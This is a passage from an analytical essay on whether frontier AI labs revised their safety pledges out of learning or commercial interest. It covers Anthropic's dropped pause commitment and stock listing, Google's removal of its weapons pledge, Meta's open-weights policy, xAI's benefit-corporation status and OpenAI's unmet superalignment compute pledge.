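4. A careful lab at the frontier makes its rivals more careful.

Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needs large models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only with large models. Researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on small ones are unlikely to prove it. Anthropic also wanted its own models because researchers with only API access can't examine a model's inner workings or freely retrain it.

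Amodei calls the expected effect on rivals a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

But another strong lab also pushes the others to move faster. Critics raised this objection to OpenAI when it set out to be a counterweight to Google, and Amodei accepts part of it, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". Matuschak complained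 in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, that it never discussed incentives. He expected the founders, funders and employees to face strong incentives to speed up, and wanted Anthropic to explain how it would resist them.

A commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, made a rough numerical case for taking part, supposing that things go well 80% of the time if a careful lab develops advanced AI quickly and 60% of the time if anyone else does. On these numbers, a careful lab that dropped out alone would lower the odds of a good outcome. But the numbers leave out the lab's effect on the race. If the lab has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, its presence raises the overall odds of a good outcome from 60% to 65%. If the extra competition lowers everyone's odds by more than five percentage points, the world would have been safer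 without the lab. Nobody has measured that effect, so the argument for founding Anthropic has been neither proven nor disproven.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic tried to show that it could take part in the AI race without speeding it up much. It wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making AI more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". As an example, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

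Anthropic was describing a practice here and did not promise to stay behind its rivals. In the same document, it warned that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier" and called the choice between these dangers a balancing act.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. The charge concerns impressions, which are weaker evidence than a written pledge, but it fits what Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. Anyone who invested or took a job because of that understanding had good reason to care whether Anthropic kept to it.

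### Did Claude 3 break a promise?

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most common tests. A critic on the forum objects that Anthropic described Opus and later models as advancing the frontier but did not clearly acknowledge that its policy had changed. If Anthropic's leaders had attracted money and staff with an understanding about restraint, they dropped that understanding once they had a model good enough to lead.

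Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had published nothing that ruled out releasing Claude 3. GPT-4 had been on sale for almost a year by then. Rival labs could learn little about what was possible from a somewhat better model, so Anthropic could have released Claude 3 and still believed it was not speeding up the field much.

On the available evidence, Anthropic gave up a practice that outsiders had some reason to take for a policy, but it did not break a written promise. If its leaders knew that people were relying on the practice, they owed those people an explanation.

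Amodei has since named a lesson of the kind that the learning view needs, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that is reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the race to the top works far better if the company practising it is at the frontier, and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". But he did not say when he learned it, so it may have come after Claude 3, and it also happens to favor selling the best model. Calvin had complained, among other things, about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with a policy of second-best models. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that comment better.

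### The promise to pause

Anthropic's firmest promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued on 19 September 2023. In March that year, it had said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause their development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

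People can agree on a conditional pause without settling whether AI is already too dangerous to build. A lab that expects its safety work to keep up can commit to the pause without giving anything up immediately, and a pessimist can support it because it should stop the lab if the safety work falls behind. But this only works if the lab still honours the condition once stopping would mean a large sacrifice.

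Anthropic issued a second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024. The new version distinguished more clearly between dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they required, and it allowed six months between full rounds of testing, up from three. It kept the commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped more than a year later. But Anthropic also said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

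Anthropic made that change on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, and Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the new reasoning. The table shows both quotations beside headings from the 2026 policy.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
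|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic must "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | No automatic pause |
| The test | Whether scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" | Anthropic's own judgement, explained in published "Risk Reports" |
| Other labs | The pause does not wait for them | The policy includes "Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and "Commitments Related to Competitors" |
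| Reasoning | A lab should not build what it can't yet make safe | If only careful labs pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" |

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Shapero reported that Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

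The competitive reason is therefore public, without any need for leaked emails. It is also a long-standing safety reason, since Scott Alexander had worried in 2015 that a careless developer would overtake a careful one. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal from more than two years with the policy. Its main lesson about the pause was that too few labs and governments had followed its example, although it had expected them to.

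That expectation was partly right. GovAI points out that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But those laws don't require a rival to stop training when Anthropic stops.

Anthropic knew about the competition when it made the promise, which weakens its explanation. In March 2023 it had warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies deployed AI they could not trust. A promise to pause is most useful in such a race. A board member defended the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Ulysses had himself tied to it because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them.

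Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic can reply that it had also promised to update the policy regularly, and that the new version has additions, including a safety roadmap. Still, the new version is a reversal, because Anthropic may now continue training in the situation in which it once said it would stop. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026.

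### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock listing

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that someone could overrule its managers, which matters when a company can rewrite its own safety policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

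Shortly before the filing, the Trust's appointees did not hold a majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted seven seats. The Trust could fill four of them, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The Trust could presumably have restored its majority by filling the vacant seat.

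The listing preserved the Trust's right to choose most directors but gave the founders more power over everything else. The seven founders now jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees received a class of stock that lets them vote on a few questions.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the listing, loops had found nothing in the company's certificate that let shareholders overrule the Trust, but thought a large majority of them could probably dissolve it under the Trust's own agreement, which is not public. OpenAI's staff overruled their board in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff now have a formal vote, which they could use to protect the company's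 mission or the value of their shares.

Outside investors have little formal control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that after most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. It adds that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules because the Trust controls the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee.

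If labs weaken their promises because shareholders vote for profit, this structure should protect Anthropic's promises better than OpenAI's structure protected its own. But investors can pressure a company without votes if it keeps needing their money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The listing on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

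### "Not a safe AI company"

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led a public attack on Anthropic the day before the listing with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the signatories a rare coalition. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

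The signatories would probably not agree on what a safe AI company looks like. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they included both Nobel laureates and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Nate Soares, who had criticised OpenAI's plans in 2023, and Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of "amoral drift", also signed. Some signatories, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have competing interests.

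The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the largest change, the end of the promise to pause, because Anthropic announced and defended it in public. The word fits the Claude 3 episode better. The charge of racing is harder to answer because, on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

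### Restraint at Anthropic's own expense

Amodei answers his critics that Anthropic has often given up commercial advantages to be cautious. Whether a lab ever does this is one of the five questions that help to show if its revisions came from learning or from commercial pressure. There are more examples from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

The earliest case is from 2022, when Anthropic had a chatbot model, Claude, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic held it back, giving up the chance to be first in an enormous market. This is probably the best example from before 2025 of a lab forgoing money for safety. However, Anthropic is the main source for its own motive, and it explained the decision publicly only in the month it put Claude on sale. The company was also about a year old and might have struggled to serve millions of users. The decision was in keeping with Anthropic's founding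 rationale, which it revised only later, in a profitable direction.

In 2026 Anthropic gave up a $200 million Pentagon contract. 虎嗅网 reports that the company had asked for a written promise that the military would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth only about 2% of the $9 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for at the end of 2025, but the listing could have cost far more.

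Anthropic also restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model that year, although it could have sold it widely. Amodei counts the delay among the choices that hurt the company commercially, along with strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. 凤凰网 mentions the US Commerce Department's 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, which may have been one such pressure.

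The clearest case came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

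Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Using the group's model, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought the 14-day wait more useful. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

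Lifland's figure measures how much the delay helped safety, not how much Anthropic gave up. A company can lose customers and prestige by falling six weeks behind even if the world gains only a few days, so the small benefit doesn't show that the sacrifice was fake. The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. One LessWrong commenter suspected that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim of this kind.

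The circumstances also made restraint easier than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI had already paused its training that autumn, and Anthropic had just completed its record share sale. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called on the whole industry to slow down, so Anthropic would have looked insincere if it had done nothing itself.

In November Anthropic held back a training run on its own because its security and alignment were not good enough. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay was close to what the 2023 policy would have required, but no policy now obliged Anthropic to do it, and it could choose both the standard and the length of the delay. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators roughly the access that employees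 have, so they may be able to check when the run was originally due to start.

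## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: do other owners revise differently?

A powerful owner can protect a lab's promises from outside investors, but the promises at Meta and xAI did not last long. Zuckerberg qualified his written commitment to open weights after a year, and xAI kept its legal duty to benefit the public for at most about 14 months. Google kept its pledge not to build weapons for almost seven years, then dropped it about a year after OpenAI relaxed its own rules on military use.

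### DeepMind's terms of sale

Unlike OpenAI's founders, who wanted to keep AGI from belonging to one big company, DeepMind's founders sold their lab to Google and tried to attach conditions. According to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*, Google paid $600 million in January 2014, and early investors earned a 5,000% return. One of those investors, Peter Thiel, had provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Thiel had said in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about advanced AI taking too long to arrive, so DeepMind already had a backer who wanted faster progress before Google bought it.

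Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to an ethics board, and the feature reports that a legal agreement gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. On paper, that was a more specific safeguard than OpenAI had at its launch, but outsiders can't tell whether it worked. Google and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, and in March 2026 Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* still called the board "a mystery".

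DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for independence, so they seem to have wanted more protection than this. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. The Wall Street Journal reported that they thought a single company should not control AI this powerful. Google called off the talks in late April 2021, and a board of mostly Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

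Google did not publicly give a safety reason for refusing. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* suggests a commercial reason: Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make some money from its researchers. Google could easily afford those losses, so financial need can't explain its decision, whereas OpenAI cites financial need to explain its own. Google may still have wanted to keep what it had paid for.

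### The weapons pledge

Google's 2018 pledge began with protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge was more an ethical limit than a method of keeping AI under control, but it was specific enough for outsiders to notice when Google removed it.

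Google removed it on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, who had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, another Google executive. They wrote that countries were competing to lead in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

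In their post, Hassabis and Manyika named no particular event or finding that had changed Google's position, and they did not explain why supporting national security required dropping the limit on weapons. They may have learned something relevant since 2018. Drones had changed the war in Ukraine, and Chinese labs had nearly caught up with American ones, so someone could reasonably conclude that refusing to help democratic armies had become more dangerous than helping them.

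The commercial explanation isn't simple either. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company had in 2024. Google may have wanted a share of the much larger market for government cloud computing, or good relations with an administration that had taken office two weeks before the change. It already had military contracts, and TIME reported that about 200 people at DeepMind had signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end them.

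OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies that November. Three companies with different owners therefore moved in the same direction within 13 months. All three could learn from the same events, but they also shared a customer, the American government.

### When DeepMind began to hold back papers

DeepMind never promised to publish everything, and Hassabis had warned Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk. Yet DeepMind remained one of the most prolific publishers in the field for years afterwards. (There is no contradiction in this, because a paper gives away less than code does.)

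The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. It now held back "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, and researchers had to convince more people before they could publish. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company did not want competitors to benefit from its work. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research.

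Hassabis had held the safety argument against openness for nine years by then, so a new belief about openness can't explain the timing. He could say that the models had become more dangerous while his view stayed the same. But the commercial situation had also changed. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a method that Google researchers published in 2017, and five months after ChatGPT's launch Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up its work. An anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper because it made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with its rivals. That decision is particularly hard to explain by safety, and if the account is accurate, the new rules protected Google's reputation as well as its secrets.

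OpenAI's history with openness was similar. By January 2016, a leader at each lab had a safety reason for secrecy, but both labs kept publishing until their rivals had more to gain from reading the results.

### Meta's case for open weights

Meta never claimed that a nonprofit or a staged release would make AI safer. In February 2023 it gave the first Llama model to approved researchers only, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta made the next version widely available that July. Zuckerberg published his fullest defence of this policy, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a year later with Llama 3.1.

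Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate harm. He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because many people can examine and test them, as they do with open-source software. He relied on a balance of power to limit deliberate misuse by individuals or small groups. If everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions can keep a criminal in check by running them on far more computers. Powerful states are a harder case, but Zuckerberg thought a state such as China would probably steal closed models anyway, so American secrecy would mostly deprive startups, universities and small businesses of them.

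The second argument is close to what OpenAI's founders believed in 2015, and it has the same weakness. More computers help a defender only if the defence depends mainly on computing. A hospital with a large data centre still can't vaccinate people against a new disease before someone has made the vaccine. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because an expert can learn much less from a model's weights than from a program's code, and Meta can't make everyone replace a faulty copy.

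Zuckerberg was unusually frank about Meta's interests. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving Llama away did not cost Meta the revenue it would cost a lab that depended on such sales. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's platform, as Meta's apps depended on Apple's. The letter therefore makes both a safety case and a business case for the same policy, and while both hold, it is hard to tell which one drives it. If Meta started selling access to models, the business case would weaken but the safety case would not, which would test whether the safety case was enough to sustain the policy.

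Zuckerberg had left himself an exception, saying in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities changed in kind and he no longer thought releasing them openly was responsible. In July 2025 he seemed to be preparing to use that exception. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he wrote in a letter about "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source". A spokesperson said that Meta still planned to release leading open models and had never released everything.

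Zuckerberg did not point to a Meta model that had shown the qualitative change he had described. Meta's most recent model, Llama 4, had disappointed many developers that April. In June, however, Meta had put more than $14 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. Adopting a safety rule before it is needed is better than waiting, but this one came just as Meta began spending heavily on models it might not want to give away.

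### What Meta opened and kept closed in 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from the new lab, in April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*) and an improved version in July (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). It first published weights for a version of Muse Spark on 15 October.

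Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) still presents openness as good for safety, calling open weights "part of how safety work advances across the field". Meta gave the model additional safety training and said it met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than four times as many as GPT-3, yet it can run on two desktop computers. This weakens OpenAI's 2020 argument that few besides big companies could run such models.

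Meta also wrote that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models". But a few days earlier it had announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, without releasing their weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places both among the best models from any company, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's and Google's. He ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models that had been available for two to three months.

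Meta has settled on nearly the same policy as OpenAI. It publishes a model no better than what people can already download and keeps its strongest one closed. Either caution or commercial interest could lead a lab to this policy. It is cautious because the open model adds little to what a criminal could already get, although it may add more than the rankings suggest, since Lambert finds that people adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar quality.

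Zuckerberg's 2024 letter helps separate the commercial explanation from the safety one, because Meta's business later changed. By October 2026 Meta was offering developers a Meta Model API and had put a price on some uses of its open model. Lambert reports that a company with revenue of more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta to use the open model in a product, and that other open-model developers use such terms to get a share of the revenue when someone resells their models. The business case for giving everything away had weakened in the way the letter implied, and Meta had stopped doing so. An API should not have affected the safety case for openness. This supports the commercial explanation, though the support is weaker because Zuckerberg had mentioned a safety exception before the API existed.

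### xAI's legal duty and its old models

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Around that time, he attacked OpenAI in a tweet for becoming a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023) and signed an open letter asking labs to pause the development of giant AI models. When he introduced xAI that summer, he argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This safety rationale expresses a hope about how such an AI would behave and sets no limits on the company that builds it.

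xAI's legal form imposed a weak limit. Peterson reports in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* that the company was a for-profit benefit corporation in Nevada. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, and The Decoder adds that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC described in August 2025. It made no announcement and gave no reason. Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission about ten weeks before that date, and xAI announced a $6 billion investment round later in May. The timing suggests that investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but they had put money into Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, so the status can't have been much of an obstacle. xAI may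 simply have wanted to avoid the paperwork. Either way, nobody has claimed that it learned something about AI safety.

The lawsuit seems to have prompted xAI's first open release. About a week after suing, Musk wrote that xAI would open-source Grok within days, AFP reported. The company published the weights on 17 March 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*). xAI had trained this version in October 2023 and had not tuned it for any particular task. Eleven days after the release, it announced a better model, Grok-1.5, without releasing the weights.

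xAI published its next set of weights in August 2025, when it released a 2024 model, Grok 2.5, a month after launching Grok 4. The new licence was stricter. It restricted commercial use and forbade anyone to use the model to train other large ones, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and in February 2026 he answered "Yes" when someone asked whether it was coming, as TechBriefly (2026) reported.

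Waiting until a model is out of date could be a safety policy, since a lab can watch how customers misuse the model before permanently giving up control of it. Waiting also means xAI never gives away anything it is trying to sell. In 2016 Musk answered "Yup" to the idea that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, and that answer fits xAI's practice much better than his lawsuit does.

### What Musk said under oath

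OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about xAI in April 2026, after SpaceX had acquired it. Musk said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He also admitted that xAI's advanced models were not open source, answering "No, but it will" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026).

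These statements deserve some weight because they hurt Musk's case. He had started a for-profit lab while believing that profit makes AI somewhat more dangerous. His defence was that he had never objected to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". This is a coherent complaint about how OpenAI treated its donors but a weak position on safety, because a profit motive should be just as risky in a company that was never a charity.

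Savitt asked why, if nonprofit control mattered so much, Musk had not set up another nonprofit. Musk replied that he had already created OpenAI and asked, "Why would I create another one?", according to Piedmont Exedra. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he told the court OpenAI's leaders "stole it". But losing a nonprofit is a reason to protect the next one better. Musk also joined with for-profit investors when he tried to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025.

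Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about the February 2018 staff meeting on Musk's departure, where Musk said he would pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam said Musk wanted to build it very fast because he was "very worried that someone else" would do the wrong thing with it. When Achiam told him this sounded reckless, Musk called him a jackass. KTVU reports that Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy for standing up for safety. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so he is hardly neutral, but his story fits the founding emails, in which the danger was always that somebody else would build AGI first. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) summarised Savitt's suggestion that Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel", which could also be said of several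 other founders.

### How much five labs can prove

The table compares a main revision at OpenAI and at Anthropic with those at the other three labs.

| Lab | Founding rationale or early position | Revision | Stated reason | Business interest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open research keeps one company from controlling AI | Withheld GPT-4's methods, March 2023 | Competition and safety | Selling access to its models |
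| Anthropic | A lab should pause if its safeguards fall behind | Dropped the automatic pause, February 2026 | Careless rivals would set the pace | Keeping up with rivals |
| Google DeepMind | No single company should control AGI | Google ended talks on independence, April 2021 | No public safety reason | Earning money from a loss-making lab |
| Google DeepMind | Published widely, without a promise to | Delayed "strategic" papers, reported April 2025 | Teams could still publish | Protecting Gemini from competitors |
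| Google | AI should not serve as a weapon | Removed the pledge, February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Government customers |
| Meta | Open weights are safer | Warned of limits in July 2025, kept its best models closed in 2026 | New risks from superintelligence | Heavy investment, later an API |
| xAI | A company should benefit society | Ended benefit-corporation status by May 2024 | None | Raising $6 billion |

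Every revision in the table suited the business of the lab or its owner, but this is less damning than it looks because the table lists only promises that changed. A lab has little reason to revise a promise that doesn't burden it. The table also omits promises that labs kept at some expense, such as Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits.

The labs are also not independent of one another. OpenAI's founders started it because Google had bought DeepMind, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk co-founded both OpenAI and xAI. Thiel backed DeepMind and then OpenAI. Musk testified that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, according to the Miami Herald. When one lab stops publishing, the others put themselves at a disadvantage by continuing, so one lab's commercial decision can spread to all of them.

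A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that labs follow only the evidence, and that the evidence is as likely to favor an expensive change as a profitable one. Five labs with separate evidence would all make profitable changes once in 32 times. If copying leaves just two independent decisions, all five would do so once in four times. If they all respond to the same evidence, as the learning view assumes, they would do so half the time, and we would learn hardly more from five labs agreeing than from the behaviour of one.

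The disagreement between OpenAI and Meta is more informative. In 2023 and 2024 both were considering much the same technology, but OpenAI concluded that publishing weights was becoming unwise, while Meta concluded that it was safer. Researchers with no product to sell were also divided, so both companies may have been sincere, but it is suspicious that each company's conclusion suited its business so well.

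Comparing a single lab with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its owner and much of its history stay the same. Meta is the best case, since Zuckerberg wrote down his business reason for openness before the business changed. Its policy then moved in the direction he had implied, but its models also became much more capable in the same two years. To separate the effect of business from that of capability, we would need a lab whose models became more dangerous while its business stayed the same, and none of the five fits.

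## Promises that can be checked: how many were kept?

A lab that changes course can nearly always say that it kept its purpose and changed only its method. That is harder to say about a promise with a number, a date or a named action. The leading labs have made many such promises since 2023. They have mostly published the documents they said they would, but have done much worse on promises to hold something back, and OpenAI apparently failed to keep the best-known promise to commit resources to safety.

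### Twenty percent of what, and when?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of its pledge of computing power. At the top, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it added the words "over the next four years" and pledged the same share to the problem as a whole, to which it expected many teams to contribute.

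"Secured to date" most naturally means the chips that OpenAI owned or had reserved by July 2023. The South China Morning Post paraphrased the pledge in words that could also cover chips bought later. The schedule was even less clear. According to one insider in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

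These readings differ a great deal in practice. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. In the first year, the researchers should have had 20,000 chips on the first reading and 5,000 on the second. On the third, they might have had only 1,000, with 17,000 to come in the final year. The pledge would also have become easier to meet as OpenAI grew. If it had ten times as many chips by 2027, even 20,000 would be only 2% of the total.

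The team that was supposed to use the chips expected a lot of computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike, one of the team's leaders, as writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### What the team received

In May 2024 about six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. It got a share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Murati helped make the decisions. The team published an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

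Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, but Leike's public complaint when he resigned supports their account. The sources disagreed about when the problem started. Five said it got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more computing power. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. That account is worse for OpenAI, because a shortage that came before the boardroom crisis can't be blamed on it.

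OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman had replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". According to Kahn, they now wanted to focus on testing models under development instead of theoretical work on future ones. That shift doesn't explain why OpenAI had not supplied the computing power, though it could justify a different research programme.

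Less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Alignment researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people building new models, but the change also left no single team that could complain about not receiving its 20%.

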